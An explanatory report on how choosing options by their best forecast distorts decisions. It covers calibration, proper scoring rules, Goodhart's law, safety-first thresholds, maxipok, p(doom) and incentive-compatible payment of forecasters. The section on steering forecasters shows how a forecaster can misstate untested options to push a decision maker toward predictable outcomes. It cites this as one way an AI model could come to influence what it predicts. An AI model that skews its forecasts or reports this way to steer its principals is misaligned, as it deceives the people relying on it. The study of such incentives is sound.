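# How choosing the option with the best forecast can distort decisions

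## What choosing by a forecast involves

Choosing by forecast means obtaining a prediction for each available option and taking the one with the highest or lowest number. An investor might buy the fund with the highest expected return, or a ministry might back the project with the smallest predicted chance of disaster. The forecasts may come from an expert, a market or a statistical model. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) lists weather prediction, medical diagnosis, financial investment and policy evaluation as fields in which probabilities increasingly guide decisions. The option with the best forecast may not be the best option, partly because of ordinary error and partly because choosing by forecast systematically favours certain kinds of option.

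Public bodies already work this way, or nearly so. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult statistical risk scores in pre-trial decisions. It also describes a large pilot study of a tool that recommended the employment programme it estimated would help a jobseeker most. The researchers randomised which caseworkers could see the recommendations, and those who could see them largely ignored them. Some deployed systems fail because they forecast badly. One widely used hospital model missed 67% of patients with sepsis in outside checks, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Liu and colleagues set out to explain the more puzzling cases, in which models score well for accuracy on their training data but outcomes do not improve.

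### The rule and its notation

An option, written *a*, is one of the actions, policies or outputs that someone has to choose among. The chooser can see each option's forecast, F(a), but not its true value, V(a), which is what the option is worth to the chooser on average, counting everything the chooser cares about. Choosing by a forecast means taking the option with the highest F(a), or the lowest when F measures something bad.

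Choosing the option with the best forecast is good decision theory in the right conditions. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives the rule that an agent who cares only about average results should take the action with the highest expected utility, given everything observed. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) states the same rule in terms of costs and adds the condition that the decision maker trusts the forecast. If F(a) equalled V(a) for every option, the option with the best forecast would also be the best option.

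When outcomes differ from forecasts, two things can go wrong. The chosen option may turn out worse than its forecast, which is disappointment, or another option may have been better, which is a bad choice. If every forecast is too high by the same amount, the chosen option will disappoint but will still be the best one, because the ranking doesn't change. Errors that differ between options can change the ranking and lead to a bad choice.

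### One agency, two programmes

Suppose an agency must protect a valley from floods by either building a barrier or restoring a wetland upstream. A forecaster puts the probability of failure within ten years at 4% for the barrier and 6% for the wetland. Failure within ten years is the target, meaning the outcome being forecast. If the agency chooses the option with the best forecast, it builds the barrier. It has four questions to settle before doing so.

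The programmes may also differ in what success is worth. Suppose success is worth £10 million with the barrier and £20 million with the wetland, which also brings clean water and fish, and failure costs £50 million either way. Then V is £7.6 million for the barrier and £15.8 million for the wetland. If the agency picks the programme with the lower forecast chance of failure, it will choose the barrier, the worse programme, even if both forecasts are exactly right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) makes the general point that a correct forecast need not go with a desirable outcome.

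A forecaster may have a reason to skew the number. A firm that hopes to build the barrier obviously does, and a forecaster with no stake in either programme may too, depending on how they are paid.

The 4% may not describe what the programme would cause. It may come from the records of valleys that built barriers, and those may have been rich valleys with good drainage, where little would have flooded anyway. Courts have a cruder version of this problem. A judge chooses among release, release with conditions, money bail and detention, but the usual risk score is a single number for each defendant, with no separate forecast for each option. The decision can also change the outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* gives the example of a higher bail amount, set because of predicted reoffending, that can itself make reoffending more likely. The agency needs a conditional forecast for each programme,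 which is a forecast of the outcome if the agency chooses that programme, and it needs that forecast to reflect the programme's own effect.

The two forecasts may not be equally reliable. If the barrier's 4% comes from 2 failures among 50 barriers, one more failure would have made it 6%. If the wetland's 6% comes from 300 failures among 5,000 wetlands, one more would barely change it. The wetland's figure would then be much more precise than the barrier's, but an agency that simply picks the lower number ignores that difference.

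Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. More data on barriers would make the 4% more reliable, but it would not make the fish matter to the choice or turn a record of lucky valleys into an estimate of what barriers do.

### Calibration

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as their forecast probabilities imply, so that 4% of the programmes given a 4% chance of failure do fail. A single outcome cannot show whether forecasts are calibrated, because calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts.

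Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. Suppose that half of all programmes have a true failure risk of 1% and the other half have a risk of 9%. A forecaster who announces 5% for every programme is calibrated, and so is one who sorts the programmes correctly and announces 1% or 9%. Only the second forecaster helps the agency choose between programmes. Simeone makes the same point about a predictor that ignores all observations and always returns the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the term sharpness for what the first forecaster lacks, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. They describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

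Simeone proves that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were the truth is the best policy, on average, among all those that use only the forecast. This does not guarantee a good result in any single case. The proof also requires calibration to hold for everything the chooser sees at once, which is stricter than the ordinary test of one number at a time. For the flood agency, this means that across all the cases in which a forecaster gave 4% to one programme and 6% to its rival, the two failure rates really are 4% and 6%.

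*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* argues that forecasts also need to be well calibrated in the range that bears on the decision. A forecaster who is excellent between 20% and 80% but careless below 10% is of little help to an agency comparing 4% with 6%. The agency will also struggle to discover the poor calibration, because it sees the result only for the programme it chose. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish the correctness of conditional forecasts for options that somebody may take from their correctness for options that nobody will take, which no observation can check.

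### Proper scoring rules

If the agency pays its forecaster, it wants the payment to reward honesty. A scoring rule is a formula that converts a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with being the first to look for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950, and McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in 1956. A rule is proper when forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper when they can expect to earn less from any other report.

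The payment formula needs care because one that looks fair can reward a forecaster for misreporting. One such formula pays the forecaster p pounds if the programme fails and 1 − p pounds if it does not, where p is the reported probability of failure. A forecaster who believes the probability is 6% expects about 89 pence from reporting 6% and 94 pence from reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery note that this linear score is improper, despite its intuitive appeal.

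Two formulas dominate practice. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.
- The Brier score is −(p − y)².

This report writes the Brier and logarithmic scores as rewards, so higher is better and a perfect score is zero. Much of the recent literature drops the minus signs and treats the scores as losses, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that both conventions are in use. Some authors also sum the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles it. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

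A line of algebra shows why the Brier score works. A forecaster who believes the probability is q, and reports p, expects

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p equals q. The penalty for a small lie is small. Someone who believes 6% and reports 4%, for example, incurs an average penalty of 0.0004. The logarithmic score is harsher for probabilities near 0 and 1, and a forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

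The second term, −q(1 − q), is what an honest forecaster expects to earn, and it depends entirely on how uncertain the outcome is.

| True probability of failure | Average Brier score of an honest forecaster | Average logarithmic score of an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | −0.056 |
| 4% | −0.038 | −0.168 |
| 6% | −0.056 | −0.227 |
| 25% | −0.188 | −0.562 |
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 |
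| 96% | −0.038 | −0.168 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −0.056 |

Honest forecasters do best when the outcome is nearly certain and worst at even odds. Whether the near-certain outcome is good or bad makes no difference: a programme with a 96% chance of failing earns its forecaster as much as one with a 4% chance. This goes beyond the two formulas. Gneiting and Raftery show that a strictly proper rule always has a strictly convex curve of expected honest scores, which means that it bends upwards towards the extremes, and Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, draws the consequence that expected scores are higher when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme. (Hudson's statement fits rules that treat all outcomes alike. A lopsided rule can have its lowest point somewhere other than one half.)

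Raw scores are a poor measure of skill unless the forecasters faced the same situations, as Gneiting and Raftery illustrate with the weather. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who announces a 1% chance of rain every morning averages −0.01 on the Brier score. A far more skilful forecaster in a wet city, who correctly sorts days into 20% and 80% chances of rain, averages −0.16, a worse score.

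All of this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event, an assumption that McCarthy made explicit and that Boeken and colleagues single out. It is reasonable for tomorrow's rain but fails for the flood agency, because the agency's choice of programme depends on the forecasts. A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule can therefore gain by steering that choice.

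### Goodhart's law

The wider name for trouble of this kind is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern, who generalised the point. ("Target" in that slogan means something to aim at, where in forecasting it means the outcome forecast.)

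A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they value. When people choose by forecast, F is the proxy and V is what they value. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. They note that their categories do not match what Goodhart discussed.

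- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets very tall players who are less outstanding at basketball than they are tall.
- Extremal: hard selection leads into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Above the speed a wind gauge was built for, it may read too low, and its readings no longer track wind damage as they did in milder weather.
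- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The variants often occur together. Machine learning researchers have also adopted the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an AI system's output.

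A proxy under pressure does not always become useless, so the popular slogan overstates the case in one respect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases from benign, where more optimisation still helps, through weak, where it stops helping, to strong, where it does harm. The effect of F's imperfections therefore depends on the kind of error and the strength of the selection.

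Choosing by forecast can bias decisions towards options whose outcomes are easy to predict, whether good or bad, or towards options about which people know little. Either could happen to the flood agency. It may have chosen the barrier because the 4% came from only fifty cases and happened to make the barrier look good. In another year, a forecaster paid by the Brier score may prefer that the agency choose the programme with the most certain outcome, even if that outcome is failure. Which bias is stronger depends on what the agency asks the forecaster to predict, how it pays for the forecast, how it interprets the number, and how many programmes it compares.

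## Choosing which outcome to predict

The flood agency could have perfect forecasts and still choose the worse programme, because it asked only whether each one would fail. Most results, such as a fund's return or the size of a harvest, are a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide what level counts as failure before a forecaster can give a probability of it. The level they choose can by itself favour predictable or unpredictable options.

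### One threshold, three investments

Suppose a charity must choose where to invest its endowment and wants an income of at least £8 million a year. Suppose also that the income from each investment follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of results lie within one σ of the mean. The probability that income falls below a threshold t is then

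Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z.

Option A has a mean of £10 million and a standard deviation of £1 million. The threshold is £8 million, two standard deviations below A's mean, so A falls short 2.3% of the time. Option B has a mean of £15 million and a standard deviation of £10 million, and falls short 24% of the time. A charity that minimises the chance of falling short chooses A and gives up an average of £5 million a year, although no forecast was wrong. An option as variable as B would need a mean of £28 million to match A's 2.3%.

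Choosing A may still be sensible. When B falls short, the average shortfall is £5.9 million, compared with £0.4 million for A, so a charity that would have to close at £7.9 million has good reason to avoid B. But for a charity that could borrow, B is better on average unless each pound of shortfall costs more than about £3.50 on top of the pound itself. The failure probabilities are the same for both charities, so the trustees can't use them to decide between A and B.

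Suppose the trustees want £12 million and are choosing between A and option C, which has a mean of £9 million and a standard deviation of £5 million. C reaches £12 million 27% of the time, and A only 2.3%. If they follow the rule, they choose C, which earns less on average and is less predictable.

| Threshold | A falls short (mean 10, deviation 1) | B falls short (mean 15, deviation 10) | C falls short (mean 9, deviation 5) |
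|---|---|---|---|
| £8 million | 2.3% | 24% | 42% |
| £9 million | 16% | 27% | 50% |
| £10 million | 50% | 31% | 58% |
| £12 million | 98% | 38% | 73% |

The formula explains the reversal. The option with the lowest failure probability is the one with the highest (μ − t)/σ. If the mean is above the threshold, this ratio is positive and a smaller σ makes it larger. If the mean is below the threshold, the ratio is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero. Choosing the option least likely to fail therefore favours predictable outcomes when the threshold is low and variable ones when it is high. The choice changes from A to B at a threshold of about £9.4 million, so trustees who rounded their requirement up from £8 million to £10 million would switch to B.

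The threshold for disaster is usually low enough that most of the options under discussion avoid it most of the time, so minimising the probability of disaster tends to favour predictable options, including predictably mediocre ones. An investment that paid exactly £8.01 million every year would beat both A and B on this criterion.

### Safety first

The British economist A. D. Roy proposed the rule for investors in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, 1952). Harry Markowitz published his theory of portfolio selection in the same year. Both theories explain why investors spread their money across different assets, but Markowitz's investor weighs average return against risk, while Roy's wants to minimise the chance of a disaster.

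Roy's criterion does not need a bell curve. Jansen and colleagues (2000) explain in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* that Chebyshev's inequality made it usable. For any distribution whose mean is above the threshold, the inequality caps the chance of a shortfall at σ²/(μ − t)². The cap for A is 25%, far above the true 2.3%, and the cap for B is more than 100%, so it places no limit on B's chance of a shortfall. But ranking options by the cap gives the same order as ranking them by (μ − t)/σ, so A still wins.

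Pav (2015) writes in *Safety Third* that when returns are normally distributed, Roy's criterion equals the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of how much a fund earns above the riskless rate per unit of risk. An investor who ranks funds by their Sharpe ratios is therefore applying Roy's rule with the riskless rate as the threshold, perhaps without knowing it. Pav adapts the criterion to returns that are not normally distributed, where two funds with the same mean and standard deviation can have quite different chances of disaster.

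Roy attached a condition that would have ruled out C for the charity. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes his principle as minimising the probability of disaster while keeping expected wealth at or above the disaster level. With a threshold of £12 million, A and C both fail the condition, because their means are £10 million and £9 million. Without the condition, an investor can end up making highly leveraged bets to reach a level that the assets would not normally reach.

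The condition does not help when the threshold is low. Jansen and colleagues point out that Roy's problem becomes degenerate when the threshold is below the riskless rate, because an investor can put everything into the riskless asset, have no chance of failing and have no reason to consider anything else. They also cite Arzac and Bawa's 1977 observation that the rule can fail to rank risky assets even when one is unambiguously better. With a threshold of £8 million, for example, the rule treats a fund that always pays between £9 million and £10 million as equal to one that always pays between £90 million and £100 million, because neither can fall below the threshold.

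One solution is to make safety a requirement and then maximise something else. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, uses such a rule, lexicographic safety first, to model the choices of rice farmers. In the rule's usual form, the farmer rejects any option with too high a chance of an income below some minimum, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected income. A charity that tolerated a 5% chance of missing £8 million would still choose A, and one that tolerated 25% would choose B. The trustees now have to justify both the minimum income and the chance they will accept of falling below it, instead of just the minimum, but the rule does take some account of expected income.

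### Beating a random benchmark

The best defence of maximising a probability is that, for the right kind of target, it is the same thing as maximising expected utility. Utility here means a number U(x) for how good a result x is to the chooser, and expected utility is its average. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, replace the fixed threshold with a random one, T, which they call a benchmark. Suppose that U rises with x and is bounded, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. It then has the shape of a cumulative probability, so there is some random T for which

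U(x) = P(T ≤ x).

If T is independent of the option's result X, averaging over X gives

E[U(X)] = E[P(T ≤ X | X)] = P(X ≥ T).

The left-hand side is expected utility and the right-hand side is the chance of matching or beating the benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, derive the same result from the axioms Leonard Savage used in 1954 to justify expected utility. So if a person obeys those axioms, nobody could tell from their choices which of the two they were maximising.

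The flood agency could have used this method by drawing a benchmark at random, evenly across its range of possible results, from a loss of £50 million to a gain of £20 million. A working barrier gains £10 million, which beats the benchmark six times in seven, so the barrier's overall chance of matching or beating it is 0.96 × 6/7, or 82%. A working wetland always matches or beats the benchmark, so the wetland's overall chance is 94%. Choosing the option with the higher probability would now lead the agency to the wetland.

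A fixed threshold is the special case in which U jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else. People are rarely that sure where the jump belongs, and fairly modest doubt can change the answer. Suppose the trustees think they need about £8 million and describe their doubt by a normal distribution with standard deviation s. An option's chance of meeting the need is then

Φ((μ − 8)/√(σ² + s²)).

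B overtakes A once s passes £2.8 million. If s is £5 million, A meets the need 65% of the time and B 73%. The stranger choice at £12 million also disappears, because A overtakes C once s passes £4.3 million.

This ruin rule with an uncertain threshold is one of three interpretations of T that Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer. In another, T is what the chooser would get by walking away from the decision. They admit that none of the three completely convinces them.

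The benchmark does give a neat account of attitudes to risk. People who think low benchmarks are the most likely will be cautious about both gains and losses. Bordley and LiCalzi show that if the likely benchmarks cluster around the status quo, people will be cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid losses, a pattern that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky had described in 1979. The charity's choices of A at £8 million and C at £12 million are a crude version of this pattern.

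These arguments support a benchmark that reflects what each result is worth to the chooser, not a threshold picked because it was a round number. The benchmark must also be independent of the option. Bordley and LiCalzi describe two share portfolios that both return x, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. The return an investor needs depends on inflation, so the same x is worth less in the first case. Adjusting the returns for inflation can solve that particular problem.

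Judging an option by its chance of beating its rival can make the ranking incoherent. Paul Samuelson showed in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who always picks whichever of two options will more probably leave them better off can prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For example, three independent investments might each have three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9 for P; 1, 6 or 8 for Q; and 3, 5 or 7 for R. P has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than Q, Q has the same chance of paying more than R, and so does R of paying more than P.

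The equivalence also doesn't always hold when people judge results on several scales at once, such as flood damage and fish stocks. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes can't take this form, although some well-known families can. If value grows without limit, no benchmark works, because U can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

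### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a threshold rule for the whole human future, which he calls "maxipok". Under this rule, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a global tyranny that never ends.

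In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi object to maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, because OK futures can differ a great deal in value. They imagine a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If survival without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok would still favor the government because it removes the extinction risk.

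Their general formula splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript x for the action and b for doing nothing in particular. Treating catastrophe as worth zero, the change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

For the world government, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Maxipok depends only on the first. The 5% loss is an assumption, and maxipok would give the right answer if the loss were below 1%.

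Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, from Flourishing, how good the future is if it does, and argues that there is more room to improve Flourishing. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will on average be 30% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 27% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 30%, while raising Flourishing from 30% to 40% would raise it to 36%.

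Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures came in only two kinds, very good and nearly worthless. Expected value would then depend only on the probability of the good kind. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply like this. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption Dichotomy and mostly reject it. Even if any decent civilisation would drift towards the best possible one, an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care. Value may have a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach, but badness seems to have no matching floor, so the bad futures would still differ enormously. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than almost all the others. Even if the best uses are that much better, rival groups could divide the resources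 and only some might use their share well, so the future could land anywhere between worthless and excellent.

Maxipok could also hold without Dichotomy if the effects of everything people do now, apart from preventing catastrophe, fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this century may lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power more or less permanently, for instance when people hand control to advanced AI.

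Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that it attacked too strong a claim. Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, and one commenter argued that it should therefore be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. The same commenter suggested that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough to support maxipok, because most of the permanent changes that move humanity away from the best futures may destroy more than 90% of the value and would then count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter thought maxipok easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to lock in.

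These replies are reasonable, and the world-government case does not refute them. It shows that maxipok can go wrong, which anyone who calls it a rule of thumb would accept, but it doesn't show how often. However, the replies justify maxipok only as a convenience. Someone who already knows that an action will make every surviving future 5% worse has no reason to leave that out of the calculation.

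### p(doom)

In discussions of AI, people often give their p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Minimising p(doom) amounts to following maxipok for the risk from AI if "doom" means existential catastrophe, but people often use the word differently. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could honestly give a p(doom) near zero if they take "doom" to mean extinction. The definition can also change how policies rank. A policy that replaced a risk of extinction with an equal risk of permanent tyranny would lower p(doom) if "doom" means extinction, but not if it means existential catastrophe, which includes permanent tyranny.

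Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, proposed in 2022 that people judge their efforts by how much they raise humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to their logarithm. Using log odds instead of probability does not change which option ranks highest, because the log odds rise whenever the probability does. It mainly helps people who disagree about the overall risk agree on the size of an improvement. If one person thinks a discovery cuts the risk from 20% to 10% and another thinks it cuts the risk from 99% to 98%, their estimates of the improvement are ten percentage points and one percentage point, but both are about one bit in log odds.

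Averaging the bits over several possible worlds is a mistake. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, depending on how hard the technical problem is. One project would raise the 1% to 5% and do nothing in the easier world, while another would raise the 50% to 70% and do nothing in the harder one. Averaging bits would favor the first project, because it gains 2.4 bits in its world and the second gains only 1.2. But the second adds ten percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the first adds two. Both measures also count every future in which humanity survives as equally good.

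Yudkowsky dislikes trading p(doom) figures. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answer reveals more about how they think the world works. Some critics find his question too binary, since a policy normally changes the probability of extinction rather than determining whether it happens. Defenders of p(doom) reply that the figure at least separates people who expect disaster from people who think it almost impossible, and that this difference often explains their disagreements about policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can estimate the figures well enough to use them in public policy.

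Yudkowsky's question does have one clear advantage for decision-makers, because the answer is about a specific option. A single p(doom) mixes the danger of each course of action with a guess about which course people will take, so it is not a conditional forecast. Someone who thinks racing ahead would be extremely dangerous, and therefore expects governments to slow down, may report a low number, which a reader could easily take as a reason not to slow down.

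## Rewarding forecasters whose answers decide the choice

Suppose the flood agency asks a forecaster how likely each programme is to succeed, chooses the programme with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster using a proper scoring rule. The agency can score only the forecast for the programme it chooses, and the forecaster can influence that choice.

### Steering towards the predictable option

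Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this situation in "Decision Rules and Decision Markets" (2010). In one of their examples, which Hudson retells, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. The decision maker follows the max rule, always choosing the option with the highest forecast chance of success. The forecaster knows the true chances and earns 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs.

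An honest forecaster sends the decision maker to the 50% option and earns 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether it succeeds or fails. A forecaster who claims that this option has only a 20% chance, and tells the truth about the other, sends the decision maker to the 25% option and expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The false 20% costs the forecaster nothing, because nobody tries that option and finds out. It halves the decision maker's chance of success.

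The forecaster's record would not reveal the lie, because every forecast that anyone can check is honest. The forecaster therefore looks well calibrated and outscores an honest rival. This harm can occur without anyone intending it. An agency that renews its best-scoring consultants' contracts will tend to keep those whose advice, for whatever reason, led it to predictable programmes. Hudson lists this kind of selection pressure as one way an AI model could come to influence the events it predicts.

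A different formula will not help if it is symmetric, meaning that the payment stays the same when "success" and "failure" swap places in both the forecast and the result. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster expects to earn as much from a 25% option as from a 75% one. If the rule is also strictly proper, they expect to earn less from a 50% option, because the expected payment is a strictly convex function of the probability. The forecaster therefore expects to earn more if the decision maker takes a 25% option instead of a 50% one, and can bring that about by understating the 50% one. Othman and Sandholm concluded that no symmetric rule gives honest forecasts under the max rule.

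| True chance of success | Logarithmic score (base 10, plus 1) | Brier score | Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.914 | −0.048 | 0.003 |
| 25% | 0.756 | −0.188 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.699 | −0.250 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 0.756 | −0.188 | 0.563 |

The figures are what an honest forecaster expects to earn if the decision maker takes an option with that chance of success.

Steering does no harm when every option is more likely to succeed than to fail. Above 50%, the symmetric scores rise with the chance of success, so the forecaster and the decision maker prefer the same option. The flood agency's barrier has a 96% chance of success and its wetland 94%, so a forecaster paid by the Brier score would prefer the barrier, which the agency's rule also recommends. The forecaster would have a reason to steer the agency away from the barrier only if another programme were more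 than 96% likely to fail. Agencies that ask about rare disasters therefore have some protection against steering, but the flood agency's rule still selects the barrier, which is worth less than the wetland.

That protection disappears when the forecast covers more than two outcomes. Suppose the charity choosing an investment asks for a full bell curve of next year's income from each one, plans to take the highest mean, and pays by the logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the actual income. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an honest forecaster expects to earn

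−½ ln(2πeσ²),

which does not contain the mean. The forecaster expects −1.42 from option A, with its mean of £10 million and standard deviation of £1 million, and −3.72 from option B, with its mean of £15 million and standard deviation of £10 million. By reporting B's mean as £9 million, the forecaster can move the charity to A and gain 2.3 points. An investment that paid about £1 million a year with a standard deviation of £0.1 million would earn the forecaster more than either.

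*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme example. The best option leads to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 1, an expert who forecasts honestly scores 1 for recommending the bad option and 1/*m* for recommending the best one, which is 0.1 if there are ten outcomes.

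### Giving the forecaster a stake in success

Othman and Sandholm also found asymmetric rules that work for a single forecaster. One of them pays 2p − p² if the chosen option succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for that option. If the true chance is q, the forecaster expects

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when the forecaster is honest, which leaves q². Since q² increases with q, the forecaster wants the decision maker to take the option most likely to succeed. In the example, the forecaster now expects 0.25 from the 50% option and 0.063 from the 25% option, and has no reason to lie about either.

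The rule works because the forecaster no longer cares only about accuracy. A forecaster who reports a probability p earns £2p more if the option succeeds than if it fails. This is like paying a total of £p² for 2p shares in the option, each of which pays £1 if it succeeds. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching x/2 pounds once the forecaster holds x shares. A forecaster who believes the option has a 50% chance of success keeps buying until the price reaches 50 pence, which happens at one share. That share costs 25 pence in total and is worth 50 pence on average.

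Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some edge cases, every proper rule for a decision maker who always follows the recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share is worth a fixed sum per unit of the decision maker's utility, and the prices don't depend on the option recommended. Owning shares makes the expert want the best option, and the decision maker can tell how good the expert thinks it is from the number of shares the expert buys.

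For the flood agency, this would mean basing the forecaster's pay on the full value of the result instead of on success. Say the agency pays £1 for every £1,000 of value. The forecaster then expects £7,600 if the agency builds the barrier and £15,800 if it restores the wetland, so will recommend the wetland. A failure would cost the forecaster £50,000, so few people would accept the contract without a fixed fee on top. The fee doesn't change the incentives because it is the same whatever the forecaster advises.

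Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, if the recommendation is to stay honest, the payment can reward the expert only for revealing the expected utility of the recommended option. It can't also reward an accurate account of how variable the results are, or of the chance of one particular outcome. Otherwise, one of two options with equal expected utility could earn the expert more because its results are easier to describe. If the other option then improved slightly, it would be the better choice for the agency, but the expert would still earn more by recommending the first. This limit has no effect when the only possible results are success and failure, since the chance of success describes the whole distribution.

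The larger drawback of paying in shares is that the decision maker has to measure what they value. Hudson objects that this is often hard to specify, and that the method can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it honestly. The agency would have to put a price on fish and clean water before it could pay the forecaster. If it counted only repair bills, the forecaster would earn more when those bills were low, and would have no reason to consider fish or clean water when giving advice.

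### Forecasters who already have a stake

So far the forecaster has cared only about the fee. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies experts who also care which option the decision maker takes. In his example, a mayor uses the forecast chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a hired banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

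Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, and fines the forecaster £100 times the squared error of the forecast. If the forecaster gets a £50 kickback when the hall is hired, they make more money on average by always saying at least 40%. Even a forecaster certain that it will stay dry would pay a fine of only £16 for saying 40%.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which adds a payment to offset the expert's interest in the decision. If the mayor pays the forecaster an extra £50 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, the forecaster gets £50 either way, and only the accuracy of the forecast affects their pay. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as they can check afterwards what the mayor decided.

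The mayor does need to know the size of the kickback. If it is really £60, the forecaster still has £10 to gain from the hall and will exaggerate whenever they believe the chance of rain is between about 8% and 40%. Larger fines narrow that range. With a fine of £10,000 times the squared error, the forecaster exaggerates only if their true belief is between about 37% and 40%, where the mayor is close to indifferent and loses little by choosing wrongly. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that the payment formula has to be steep only near the points where the decision changes.

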